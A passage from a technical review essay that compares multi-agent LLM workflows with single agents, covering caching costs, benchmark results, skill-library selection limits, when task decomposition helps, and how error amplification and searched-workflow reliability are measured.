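- Tools always return the same result for the same input.
- The choice of the next role depends only on the visible history and the tool outputs.
- The model either picks words by a fixed rule, such as always taking the most likely one, or uses the same random numbers in both versions.

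The proof is by induction. Both versions start with the same question. If their histories match before a step, they choose the same role, the model receives the same input and writes the same message, and any tool returns the same result. Their histories therefore match after the step too. (The third condition is stricter than necessary, since independent random draws from the same model would give different transcripts but the same distribution.)

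The proposition is almost true by definition, but its weak point is assuming that each role gets the same context in both versions. Searched workflows usually pass each agent only selected text. In the workflow for the milk problem, solver B doesn't see solver A's solution. If one agent plays both solvers in a continuous conversation, A's solution is already in its context when it starts on B's, so agreement between the two is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

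A continuous conversation is attractive because it can be cheaper. As a model reads text, it stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache, and it can reuse them as long as the earlier text stays the same. Let L_t be the length of the context at step t, ΔL_t the number of tokens added since the previous step, and g_t the number of tokens the model writes. The costs are then proportional to

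team: Σ (L_t + g_t), single agent: Σ (ΔL_t + g_t).

Suppose a question has 500 tokens and three roles each write 500 more. Not counting the role prompts, separate agents that each read the full history process 500 + 1,000 + 1,500 = 3,000 input tokens, while the single agent processes 1,500.

However, the exact equivalence and the savings from caching require different procedures. In the proposition, the single agent gets a new system message at every step. Changing that message makes the cache useless, because it comes first and the stored results for all later text depend on it. The experiments instead added each role's instructions to the end of the conversation. This preserves the cache, but the model's input also includes old instructions and messages that a separate agent might not have received. The proposition therefore doesn't guarantee that the cached version will score the same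 as the multi-agent workflow.

The formula also assumes that separate agents can't share a cache. AAFLOW+, the system in *Stateful Operator Abstraction with Zero-Copy Distributed KV Cache Orchestration for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026), processes a shared context once and lets several agents continue from the stored result, so teams can get some of the saving too.

### How the scores and costs changed

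The experiments covered workflows from AFlow and from OneFlow, a new search method. OneFlow uses a similar tree search but adds a second designer model, which revises each proposal to make it cheaper. The table gives scores in percent and, in brackets, the cost of running the whole test set with GPT-4o mini:

| Benchmark | AFlow, separate agents | AFlow, one agent | OneFlow, separate agents | OneFlow, one agent |
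|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 90.1 ($0.198) | 91.1 ($0.198) | 91.6 ($0.026) | 92.1 ($0.020) |
| MBPP | 78.8 ($0.393) | 78.8 ($0.283) | 81.1 ($0.070) | 81.4 ($0.063) |
| GSM8K | 93.6 ($1.134) | 92.9 ($0.697) | 93.0 ($0.623) | 93.3 ($0.387) |
| MATH | 55.6 ($2.343) | 53.8 ($2.039) | 53.4 ($0.819) | 54.1 ($0.677) |
| HotpotQA | 72.1 ($1.438) | 68.4 ($0.530) | 73.5 ($0.278) | 73.5 ($0.278) |

The largest change on coding and mathematics is AFlow's drop of 1.8 points on MATH, which is well within chance variation. The drop of 3.7 points on HotpotQA is more worrying. Scores varied by 0.2 points or less between runs, so randomness in the model's answers probably doesn't explain it. The extra history may have distracted the model, although nobody tested this directly. OneFlow's HotpotQA workflow used the same number of tokens in both versions, which suggests that it makes only one call and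 has no team for a single agent to replace.

The savings are estimates, because the experimenters couldn't control the cache of a closed model. They counted every prompt and reply in the final conversation once, as if rereading the history were free. Providers typically charge a reduced price for cached text, so a real bill would be higher. Shorter replies account for almost 40 percent of AFlow's saving on GSM8K, because its output fell from 1,107 to 840 tokens per question and output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens on this model.

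Simplifying the workflow saves much more money than merging its agents into one. Over the four coding and mathematics benchmarks, AFlow's workflows cost $4.07 with separate agents and $3.22 with a single agent. OneFlow's simpler workflows cost $1.54 even with separate agents, and they scored about as well as AFlow's.

The experimenters measured speed with Qwen-3 8B, an open model that they ran themselves. When one agent carried out AFlow's workflow on HumanEval, the score rose from 86.8 to 90.5 percent, a difference of about five problems, while the time per problem barely changed, from 55.0 to 53.5 seconds. OneFlow's workflow slowed from 4.3 to 4.8 seconds per problem, and the system completed 31 percent fewer problems per second. The cache limited the computation needed for the longer conversation, but it didn't make either workflow much faster.

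### An evolved agent against an evolved team

*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the extra roles are worth having at all. The experiment used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it away. Every role ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. An automatic procedure used past attempts to rewrite the prompts and kept each revision unless the validation score fell. The single agent had one prompt to improve, while the team had one each for a planner that set sub-goals, an executor that acted, and a critic that commented when the executor got stuck. Both searches used about the same number of model calls.

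On 134 test tasks, the original agent succeeded 65.7 percent of the time. The evolved single agent improved on this by 9.7 percentage points and the evolved team by 11.2, but the 1.5-point difference was not significant (p = 0.80). The team solved nine tasks that the single agent missed, and the single agent solved seven that the team missed. The team made 1.8 times as many calls per task as the single agent. On 80 sessions in WebShop, a simulated online store, the team averaged 0.185 out of 1 and the single agent 0.245, but this difference was not significant either.

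The ALFWorld test had too few tasks to rule out a modest benefit from the team. The 95 percent interval for the team's advantage runs from about −4 to +7 points. The equal search budget also put the team at a disadvantage. Each of its practice attempts took more calls, so it got only 64 attempts, compared with 132 for the single agent, and the search never found useful prompts for the planner or the critic. But when Dylan and colleagues gave the team as many attempts as the single agent, the two still tied at 73.9 percent.

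Their conclusion that all the value lies in the executor goes too far. When the search changed only the critic's prompt, the version with a critic scored 75.4 percent, the same as the evolved single agent. A critic can apparently make up for a weaker executor prompt, but combining a critic with a stronger executor prompt adds little. A larger model might also make better use of separate roles.

### Can a mixture of models do better?

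One agent on one model can't reproduce a workflow that uses several models. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* includes a pilot in which AFlow built workflows from GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The scores are in percent:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini only | Claude 3.5 Haiku only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 90.1 | 90.8 | 87.0 |
| MBPP | 78.8 | 83.6 | 80.0 |
| GSM8K | 93.6 | 91.2 | 93.6 |
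| MATH | 55.6 | 50.5 | 55.7 |
| HotpotQA | 72.1 | 74.6 | 75.1 |
| DROP | 83.1 | 86.8 | 85.5 |
| *Average* | *78.9* | *79.6* | *79.5* |
| *Total cost* | *$6.28* | *$22.83* | *$6.40* |

The mixture never clearly outperformed the better of the two models alone, and it was worse on both coding benchmarks. It matched Haiku's average for less than a third of the cost, but OneFlow with one GPT-4o mini agent averaged 79.4 percent for an estimated $1.71, so the mixture wasn't good value. The pilot is a weak test of mixing because it covers only one pair of models and the designer had instructions to use both whether or not this helped.

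The results are similar for two much stronger models. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model write programs for 116 recent contest problems and another review them without running them. Reviews by Claude Opus 4.7 raised GPT-5.5's score from 71.6 to 89.7 percent, but Claude alone scored 91.4 percent at about half the cost of the pair. GPT-5.5's reviews lowered Claude's score to 82.8 percent. A second model is most useful when it is better than the first, but then it may be simpler to use that model for everything.

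Some evidence also suggests that different models complement each other. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that, on a formal logic benchmark, mixed teams beat teams of the same size built from the best single model by up to 14.28 points. This is the largest of several gains on that one benchmark, so the typical benefit is probably smaller. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), only a reviewer from another model family improved accuracy significantly. A model that reviewed its own work rejected 35 percent of its correct answers and made 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 2.3 for the outside reviewer.

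Mixing models can also save money without improving accuracy. *Dr. MAS* (2026) describes a search system that uses a 7-billion-parameter model to verify and 3-billion-parameter models to search and answer. It performed almost as well as a system that used 7-billion-parameter models throughout, and it cost 41.8 percent less.

### Parallel work and separate contexts

A single conversation has to take its steps in order, so it can't run independent subtasks in parallel as a team can. But *SquidAgent* (2026) reports that parallel systems often fall short of the expected speedup and can even be slower than sequential ones. SquidAgent therefore runs subtasks in parallel only when it estimates that this will cost less than running them in sequence.

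An agent working in a single conversation also sees its earlier work at every later step, which matters for independent votes and sometimes for reviews. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. The F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were correct, was 28.6 percent for a review in a fresh session and 21.7 percent for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1 percent, not significantly worse than the fresh one.

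Working in one context can help when an agent should avoid repeating itself. *Single-Agent Generation Surpasses Multi-Agent Systems in Semantic Diversity* (2026) found that one agent produced more varied ideas than parallel agents with the same prompts, because it could see its earlier suggestions.

### When a single agent has too many skills

*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) goes further and merges the roles into one model call. Each role becomes a skill with a short description, instructions and sometimes a tool. For a mathematics problem, the model writes one reply with sections for decomposing, solving and verifying. With GPT-4o mini, this replaced three or four calls and used 54 percent fewer tokens and half the time on average. Accuracy fell from 94 to 92 percent on GSM8K and rose from 84 to 88 percent on HotpotQA. All the scores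 are even numbers, which would be consistent with a sample of only 50 questions. Both versions scored 100 percent on HumanEval, but Li checked only whether the code had valid syntax, so the result doesn't show whether the programs worked.

The approach breaks down when the model has to choose from a large library. Li built artificial libraries of up to 200 skills and asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to name the right skill for a task. Both were right more than 90 percent of the time with 20 skills and about 20 percent of the time with 200. Leaving out a term for how similar the skills are, the fitted curve is

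accuracy(n) = α / (1 + (n/κ)^γ),

where n is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a small library, κ is the size at which accuracy falls to half of α, and γ controls how quickly it falls. With α = 0.97 and the fitted values for GPT-4o mini (κ = 91.8 and γ = 1.72), the curve gives 90 percent for 20 skills, 72 for 50, 45 for 100 and 20 for 200. Li calls this a phase transition, but the curve shows a steady decline rather than a sudden collapse.

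Similar skills cause many of the selection errors. With 20 clearly different skills, both models chose correctly every time. Accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percent when the library instead held ten pairs of skills with similar descriptions, such as computing a sum and computing an average. In libraries of 60 or more skills, choosing a group first and then a skill within it raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from about 45 percent to between 83 and 85 percent. GPT-4o gained 9 or 10 points.

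These limits matter when an agent chooses its own skills while it works. They hardly affect the searched workflows, because most have only a few roles and the workflow's code determines which one comes next, so the agent never has to pick from a list.

Newer models still have this problem. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, gave three open models 82 practical tasks, the skills each task needed, and up to 1,000 irrelevant skills. The share of needed skills that the agents opened fell from 73.6 percent with no irrelevant skills to 27.4 percent with 1,000, mostly because the agents often opened none. *Skill-Use* (2026) also found that missed skills were a bigger problem than wrong choices, but most of the drop in that study came between one skill and ten.

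In experiments by Liu and colleagues, task success fell less, from 51.6 to 38.6 percent (pass@3). It returned to 51.6 percent when a separate model call first selected up to five skills from the full library. In a smaller test on ten tasks, an agent told to consider its skills before starting work identified fewer of the needed skills than a separate selection step did. At this scale, the best remedy for an overloaded single agent was a small workflow in which one call chose the skills and an agent did the work.

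## Which tasks gain from decomposition and delegation?

Decomposition and delegation help most when agents can work on the parts of a task separately and each part needs its own search for evidence. They hurt performance when each step depends on the one before it. In a study of 260 configurations, the best multi-agent team did 81 percent better than a single agent on financial research, while every team did at least 39 percent worse on a planning task. The model also has to be good enough to do the subtasks. Attempts to turn these patterns into a numerical rule have been less successful.

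### When can messages add information?

In most searched workflows, every agent gets the same question, and by Tran and Kiela's argument, messages between such agents can't add information about the answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi extends this to agents that also hold private evidence. Let Y be the correct answer, X_shared the context that all agents receive, and X_1, ..., X_K the evidence that only agent 1, ..., K receives. H is the transcript of all their messages. Then

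if I(Y; X_1, ..., X_K | X_shared) = 0, it follows that I(Y; H | X_shared) = 0.

Here I(Y; X | Z) is the information that X gives about Y to a reader who already knows Z. If the private evidence adds no information to the shared context, the transcript adds none either.

When agents hold private evidence, messages between them can be valuable even if no single message looks useful. Suppose three agents each hold one random bit, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. The first agent knows only its own bit, so it has to guess. Hearing one other agent's bit leaves the odds at 50:50, but hearing both gives it the answer. A test of each message on its own would therefore find no value in either.

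Agents that together have the right evidence must also report it and combine it correctly. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested an open model on Hidden Profile problems, where each agent sees only part of the evidence. Debate did better than independent attempts on a smaller budget, but it scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four choices. It also did worse than a placebo debate in which the messages had the wrong content.

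A team can still help when every agent sees the same question. The proposition assumes no outside feedback, but an agent that runs a program against tests gets a result that wasn't in the question. This fits AFlow's strong results with code execution. Messages can also help a limited model do more computation, though voting and longer reasoning usually do this at least as well.

Splitting the evidence among agents makes sense when it is too long for one context or when no single agent has access to all of it. If the three bits are in three files that one agent can open, that agent doesn't need a team.

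### When does splitting the work save time?

Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, calculated what a team can gain when w agents each receive an equal share of an input of length N. Their agents are idealized transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. Total work counts the steps of all agents, and time is the longest chain of steps that have to happen in order. Ignoring constant factors, the results are:

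| Task | Total work | Time | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one fact | w | constant | constant |
| Track a changing state | N | N/w + log w | w |
| Follow a chain of k facts | at most wk | k | k |

When a team of agents looks for one fact, each agent searches its own share of the input, and only the agent that finds the fact reports it. The team can handle a longer input than one agent can hold, but it isn't faster, because in this model a single agent can also find the fact in a fixed number of steps.

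A team of agents can save time on tasks that require tracking a state. If the earlier odd-or-even problem has 1,024 bits, an agent that works through them one at a time needs about 1,024 steps. Thirty-two agents can each work out whether their own 32 bits contain an odd number of ones, then merge their results in pairs over five more rounds, for a total of about 37 sequential steps. This works because each agent can reduce its block to one bit without knowing what came before.

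Agents can't work through a chain of facts in parallel. To answer "Who is the friend of Bob's boss?", one agent may know that Bob's boss is Alice and another that Alice's friend is Carol, but the second can't look up the friend until it receives Alice's name. A question with k links takes about k rounds however many agents share the facts, and the number of messages grows with the number of links. Tran and Kiela's planner and workers did worse than a single agent on multi-hop questions, many of which have this form.

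Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also prove that one agent can always do a team's job with the same total work, to within a constant factor, so in this theory a team can save time but never much compute. The number of messages needed to save time also grows with the input. These results describe ideal agents that follow the best possible procedure, so they set limits on what real teams can gain but don't predict how often those teams will make mistakes.

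### Gains on financial research, losses on planning

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team on tasks that require several rounds of searching or tool use. The 2026 version covers six benchmarks and uses models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the same prompts and tools for every system. In the "independent" team, three agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In the "centralized" team, an orchestrator assigns work to three agents and checks it. In the "decentralized" team, the agents debate. The "hybrid" team combines an orchestrator with messages between workers.

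The table shows the average success rate over all models, in percent:

| Benchmark | Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Research for a junior analyst | 34.9 | 63.1 (centralized) | about 55 (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding hard-to-find facts | 31.8 | 34.7 (decentralized) | about 21 (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 (independent) | 27.8 (centralized) |
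| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52.2 | 51.1 (hybrid) | 44.4 (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 (hybrid) | 17.0 (independent) |
| WorkBench | Email, calendar and other office tasks | 62.9 | 66.4 (decentralized) | about 56 (independent) |

On Finance Agent, the centralized team scored 28 points higher than the single agent, a relative gain of 80.8 percent. In one example, one agent looked for news about regulation, another read company filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. The single agent worked through the sources one at a time and didn't cover enough of them.

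PlanCraft is the opposite case. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, places six blocks of diorite and crafts the wall. A centralized team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were unnecessary, because looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent can see the inventory. All four teams did 39 to 70 percent worse than the single agent.

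On the other four benchmarks, the best team was never more than 3.5 points above the single agent, even though choosing the best of four teams after the fact favours teams. The average effect over all benchmarks and designs was −0.3 percent. The large effects come almost entirely from two benchmarks, so a different choice of tasks could have given a very different overall result.

Kim and colleagues' published settings suggest that compute was not matched, although they describe it as matched. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while a centralized team of three agents could take up to 45 (three steps each for five rounds), not counting the orchestrator's. In practice, teams took 1.6 to 6.2 times as many turns as the single agent. The reported success per 1,000 tokens implies that the centralized team used about three times as many tokens as the single agent.

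Part of the gain on Finance Agent may come from the extra searches, since an agent with 10 steps can open only so many documents. This makes the finance result weaker evidence that delegation helps. The PlanCraft result is stronger evidence that delegation hurts, because the teams did worse even though they took more turns. The study also has no baseline in which several independent agents vote, because its independent team only joins the outputs.

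### Does performance stop improving above 45 percent?

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation with 20 parameters to predict each system's success rate. It explains about 37 percent of the variation between configurations it wasn't fitted to (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A simpler version that uses only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360. The measures of coordination, the single agent's score and the interaction terms together add 0.013.

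The equation is better at ranking designs than at predicting scores. It correctly identified the best of the five designs in 87 percent of held-out cases, compared with 20 percent for a random choice and 54 percent for a rule based on model capability alone. But these cases come from the same six benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues tried three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, the equation predicted each time that the hybrid team would be best, and it never was.

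The study is best known for its finding that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. In the equation, the effect of adding agents is

0.040 − 0.236 P,

where P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero at P = 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45 percent. This threshold is very imprecise. The 95 percent interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the second were exactly right, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

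The second coefficient, which determines whether there is a ceiling at all, is also uncertain. Its p-value is 0.004 in the standard analysis but rises to 0.105 after a correction for the similarity of results from the same benchmark. Kim and colleagues still call the ceiling their most robust finding, because the coefficient for the single agent's score remains significant. But that coefficient is positive, which means that systems tend to do well on tasks where a single agent does well. This isn't evidence that teams gain less on those tasks. A related term remains significant after the correction (p = 0.030) and suggests that designs with more error amplification do worse when the single agent is strong.

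The scores of individual models on the two software benchmarks offer another test. The table groups models by whether the single agent reached 45 percent, and averages the scores of all four teams:

| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Models | One agent | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Below 45% | 3 | 20% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 45% or more | 6 | 68% | 56% |
| Terminal-Bench | Below 45% | 6 | 24% | 27% |
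| Terminal-Bench | 45% or more | 3 | 55% | 39% |

This fits the rule well, but chance exaggerates the pattern. Each score comes from only 20 tasks and has a standard error of around 10 points. A lucky run makes a single agent more likely to land in the upper group and makes its teams look worse by comparison, while an unlucky run has the opposite effect. Luck is unlikely to explain every case, since GPT-5 nano solved one of 20 tasks alone and five to seven in teams, depending on the team.

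Teams plausibly help less when a single agent already does well. But a single-agent score of 45 percent isn't a reliable cutoff, and the structure of the task seems to matter more. On WorkBench, the single agent scored 62.9 percent and one team still did slightly better. On BrowseComp-Plus and Terminal-Bench, the single agent scored well below 45 percent, but the best teams gained very little.

There is no good numerical measure of task structure either. Kim and colleagues give each benchmark a complexity score, but Finance Agent and PlanCraft have almost the same score (0.407 and 0.419) despite opposite results. The score also depends partly on how much teams lost on the benchmark, so it can't be used to predict those losses. HierFlow's coupling measure avoids this circularity, but it is only as accurate as the planner's graph. For now, the best approach is probably to list the subtasks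 and check which need another's result.

### An expert-built team for a synthetic finance test

Jwalapuram and colleagues designed their synthetic stock-trading problems to suit a team of agents. Each problem contains 30 days of share prices for several companies and a list of trades by two to six investors. Each investor has either bought a stock but not yet sold it, or sold one but not yet bought it. The system must find the dates on which each investor could complete the trade and reach a given profit, then name the investor with the earliest or latest such date.

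The steps for each investor have to happen in order: find the trades, add up the profit so far, calculate the price needed to reach the target, and look for dates with that price. But the work on one investor doesn't depend on the work on the others until the final comparison, so a team can work on all of them at once.

Jwalapuram and colleagues designed a team of agents by hand around this structure. A parser agent reads the question and writes the investors, the profit target and the rule for choosing the winner in a fixed format. For each investor, an extractor agent finds the relevant trades and prices, and a calculator agent works out the profit and the required price from those extracts alone. A Python program decides which agent runs next, handles the investors in parallel and makes the final comparison.

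The table gives accuracy in percent on 588 problems:

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5 | Total cost with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 20.1 | 18.9 | 48.5 | $147 |
| Vote over five answers | 22.1 | 26.1 | 57.0 | $478 |
| AFlow | 19.8 | 20.3 | 56.9 | $901 |
| DyLAN | 18.9 | 32.7 | 61.3 | $1,190 |
| Expert-built team | 22.6 | 36.1 | 96.5 | $555 |

With GPT-5, the best automatically designed system, MAS-Orchestra, scored about 63 percent, while ADAS scored only 20.2 percent, far below the score from a single answer. The expert-built team scored more than 33 points higher than MAS-Orchestra and cost less. The automatic systems therefore failed to find a good decomposition, even though one existed and the task was designed to reward it.

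It is unclear how much of the 39.5-point gain over voting comes from having several agents, because Jwalapuram and colleagues report no ablation that separates the agents from the Python program or from the expert's plan. The program guarantees that the system considers every investor and compares the dates correctly, which removes two places where a model could make a mistake. The expert also knew how the problems were constructed, and the pipeline follows that construction closely.

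Three other experiments would help explain the gain. GPT-5 could get the same plan in a single prompt, carry out the steps alone while the Python program controlled their order, or write its own program for each problem. These problems consist of lookups and arithmetic with exact rules, so a single agent with a code interpreter might well do about as well as the expert-built team. If so, the gain would come from a good plan and reliable calculation rather than from delegation.

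A shorter context may also have helped, since the calculator sees only a few extracts. The problems average about 4,300 tokens by a word-based estimate, which shouldn't be difficult for GPT-5. However, the extractor's description refers to more than 50,000 tokens, so it isn't clear how much irrelevant text the single agent had to read.

### A ceiling and a floor

Kim and colleagues found that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than 45 percent of the time, while Jwalapuram and colleagues argue that teams can't help below a minimum level of competence. The jump from 57.0 percent with a single agent to 96.5 percent with a team clearly breaks the 45 percent rule. But that rule comes from general-purpose teams, and the expert built this team for a single type of problem. A single agent that succeeds 57 percent of the time leaves 43 points to gain, and a team that fits the task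 can gain most of them.

The evidence for a floor comes mostly from GPT-4o, which improved by only 0.5 points with the expert-built team. Jwalapuram and colleagues attribute this to repeated mistakes in retrieval and calculation. With both the vote and the expert-built team, GPT-4o scored below the roughly 25 percent expected from naming one of the investors at random.

A simple model shows how a ceiling and a floor can both exist. Suppose a problem has 16 parts, such as four steps for each of four investors, and any mistake ruins the answer. If an agent gets each part right with probability q, and the coordination works with probability c, the team's accuracy is

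c · q^16.

With c = 0.97, the team scores 94 percent when q is 0.998, 83 percent when q is 0.99, and 43 percent when q is 0.95. A single agent that scores 57 percent would lose to the first two teams and beat the third, while one that scores 95 percent would beat all three. So a team helps when the model is very reliable on the parts but unreliable on the whole task, provided the parts can be separated.

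A model that scores low on a whole task can still benefit from working in a team. On SWE-bench Verified, the two models with the lowest single-agent scores, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash, gained the most from teams. They may have been able to do many of the individual steps but not a whole repair alone.

Some other evidence suggests that teams help only when the underlying model is large enough. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, had up to eight agents on the same model discuss questions in turn. Teams of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did no better than a single agent. With 70 or 72 billion parameters, accuracy typically rose at first and then fell as the team grew, most sharply in abstract algebra and formal logic. But the samples were tiny, with 17 questions per subject, each asked three times. In a version with a fixed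 context length, the larger Qwen model's accuracy on abstract algebra rose from 61 percent with two agents to 73 percent with four, a difference of six answers out of 51.

The workers' ability may matter more than the orchestrator's. Kim and colleagues combined a strong and a weak model from the same company on BrowseComp-Plus. For all three companies, strong workers with a weak orchestrator scored 2 to 5 points higher than the reverse. With 100 questions, none of these differences is strong evidence on its own, but they fit the idea that a team depends on agents that can do the subtasks.

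### Can small models beat a larger one on logic puzzles?

Searched workflows sometimes let small models beat a much stronger model. In their study of 28,568 workflows, Cadet and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same logic puzzles without a workflow. It scored 10.0 percent on a navigation puzzle, while workflows using the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano averaged 89.1 percent. The workflows also did better on magic squares (35.9 against 3.3 percent) and on a stack-rearranging puzzle (84.9 against 46.7 percent).

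These comparisons give the workflows several advantages. GPT-5.4 had one attempt at each puzzle, while a workflow could make up to 20 calls. The search also scored the workflows on the same 20 puzzles it used to improve them. For the navigation puzzle, another table gives an average of 56.1 percent over all workflows. The 89.1 percent is therefore probably an average of the best workflow from each search, although Cadet and colleagues don't explain the difference.

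The navigation result is also odd because GPT-5.4-mini solved 15.0 percent without a workflow, slightly more than the larger model. Small models can solve this puzzle almost perfectly with a workflow, so both models may have done badly partly because of the answer format or because they misunderstood the instructions. If so, a better prompt might fix much of the problem without additional agents.

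Cadet and colleagues suggest that workflows are most useful on puzzles that require working through constraints repeatedly, but their results are mixed. GPT-5.4 beat the workflow average on 7 of the 26 puzzles, including a version of Sudoku (58.3 against 44.3 percent) and logic-grid puzzles (51.7 against 37.7), both classic constraint problems. Extra calls and better prompts can make up for a weaker model on some puzzles, but the results don't show which feature of a puzzle makes this possible.

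### Research on the web

*How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (Anthropic, June 2025) describes a research system in which a lead agent divides a question among subagents that search in parallel. The system did 90.2 percent better than a single agent on Anthropic's internal evaluation, but Anthropic reports that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat.

Broad research questions suit a team because each subagent can follow its own line of enquiry and read documents that the others never see. But the 15-fold figure for token use compares a team with a chat, while the 90.2 percent gain is over a single research agent, so the two figures don't show how many extra tokens the gain required. Without a comparison to a single agent on the same token budget, it is also unclear how much of the improvement came from reading more.

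Results conflict on BrowseComp-Plus, another research benchmark. Kim and colleagues found that the best team raised Gemini 3.0 Pro from 36 to 50 percent and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34 to 48 percent, but GPT-5.2 only from 45 to 48 percent. In the audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues, every team with GPT-5 did worse than a single answer.

Working alone, GPT-5 answered 83 percent of the questions correctly in the audit, while the newer GPT-5.2 answered only 45 percent correctly in the other study. The difference must come largely from the setup, such as how the agents searched the documents or how many steps they could take. Some of the Gemini models' gains may therefore come from the team making up for a weak search setup, and a single agent with better tools might not need the team.

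### Task features and their expected effects

The effects below are for a team compared with a single agent on the same model.

| Feature of the task | Expected effect of a team | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate parts that each need their own search | Often a large gain, some of it from extra compute | Finance Agent in the study by Kim and colleagues; Anthropic's research system |
| Many exact steps with a structure known in advance | Large gain from a pipeline built for the task, but little from automatic design | Synthetic finance test by Jwalapuram and colleagues; no test separates the agents from the code |
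| Evidence that no single agent can see or hold | Messages are necessary, but agents may fail to combine what they know | Proof and Hidden Profile experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi |
| A long input that agents can summarize in separate blocks | Less waiting time, but no large saving in total work | Proofs by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues |
| Steps that each need the previous result | No gain in speed, and often lower accuracy | PlanCraft; bounds for chains of facts |
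| The same question for every agent, with no tools | No new information, so any gain has to come from extra computation | Proof by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi |
| A single agent that already succeeds often | Usually a small gain or a loss, but with no reliable cut-off at 45 percent | Kim and colleagues; the expert-built team with GPT-5 is an exception |
| Subtasks that the model can't do reliably | Little or no gain | GPT-4o on the synthetic finance test |

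## How reliable are searched workflows?

A searched workflow will usually do worse in use than its validation score suggests. Many searches choose a winner by its score on a few dozen questions, and luck alone can raise that score by more than ten points. Others use a language model as the judge, and the search can favor workflows that benefit from the judge's biases. Workflows also tend to lose some accuracy on new kinds of questions, though the average loss is smaller than the most alarming figures suggest. In one experiment, a search raised a workflow's score by deleting the agents that checked the work.

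### How errors build up

Suppose a workflow has five steps in a row, each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, and any mistake ruins the answer. The workflow then succeeds about 77 percent of the time (0.95^5). If a checker repairs 60 percent of the errors after each step, the success rate per step rises to 98 percent (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.6), and the success rate of the workflow rises to about 90 percent (0.98^5).

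This assumes that the checker never changes a correct result to a wrong one. If it does so for 3.2 percent of correct results, each step's accuracy falls back to 95 percent, the same as without checks. On GSM8K, ChatEval's debates made six correct answers wrong for every wrong answer they corrected.

A checker that runs on the same model as the worker may also approve a wrong result for the same reason the worker produced it. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, proves limits on how far a second approval can suppress errors, accounting for the correlation between the two agents' mistakes. Running a program against tests is a better check because the result doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

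### What does "error amplification" measure?

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for a team with a central coordinator. Their measure, trace-level error amplification, uses the tokens in execution logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. A single agent has a value of 1 by definition. The figures therefore don't mean that independent agents give 17 times as many wrong answers.

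A second measure, task-level amplification, is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Kim and colleagues put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The table calculates it from their average success rates, which gives slightly lower values:

| Design | Trace-level amplification | Average success | Task-level amplification | Coordination failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 | none possible |
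| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 | 0% |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 | 3.2% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 | 12.4% |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 | 1.8% |

The trace-level figures are hard to reconcile with their definition. Independent agents never communicate, so they have no coordination failures, yet their amplification is by far the highest. They also took only 1.6 times as many turns as a single agent, so a 17-fold increase in work is unlikely.

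Trace-level amplification did not significantly predict success in the regression (p = 0.658), and neither did its interaction with the number of tools (p = 0.332). Only its interaction with the single agent's score was significant. But this is a weak test, because each design has one amplification value for all six benchmarks. With five designs, a regression can hardly separate amplification from overhead or efficiency, which also have one value per design.

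Single agents failed to use information they already had in 15.8 to 25.2 percent of cases, compared with 8.3 percent for agents with a central coordinator and 24.1 percent for independent agents. A coordinator that compares the workers' results can apparently catch these omissions, although this didn't raise the average success rate.

### The luck of the best score

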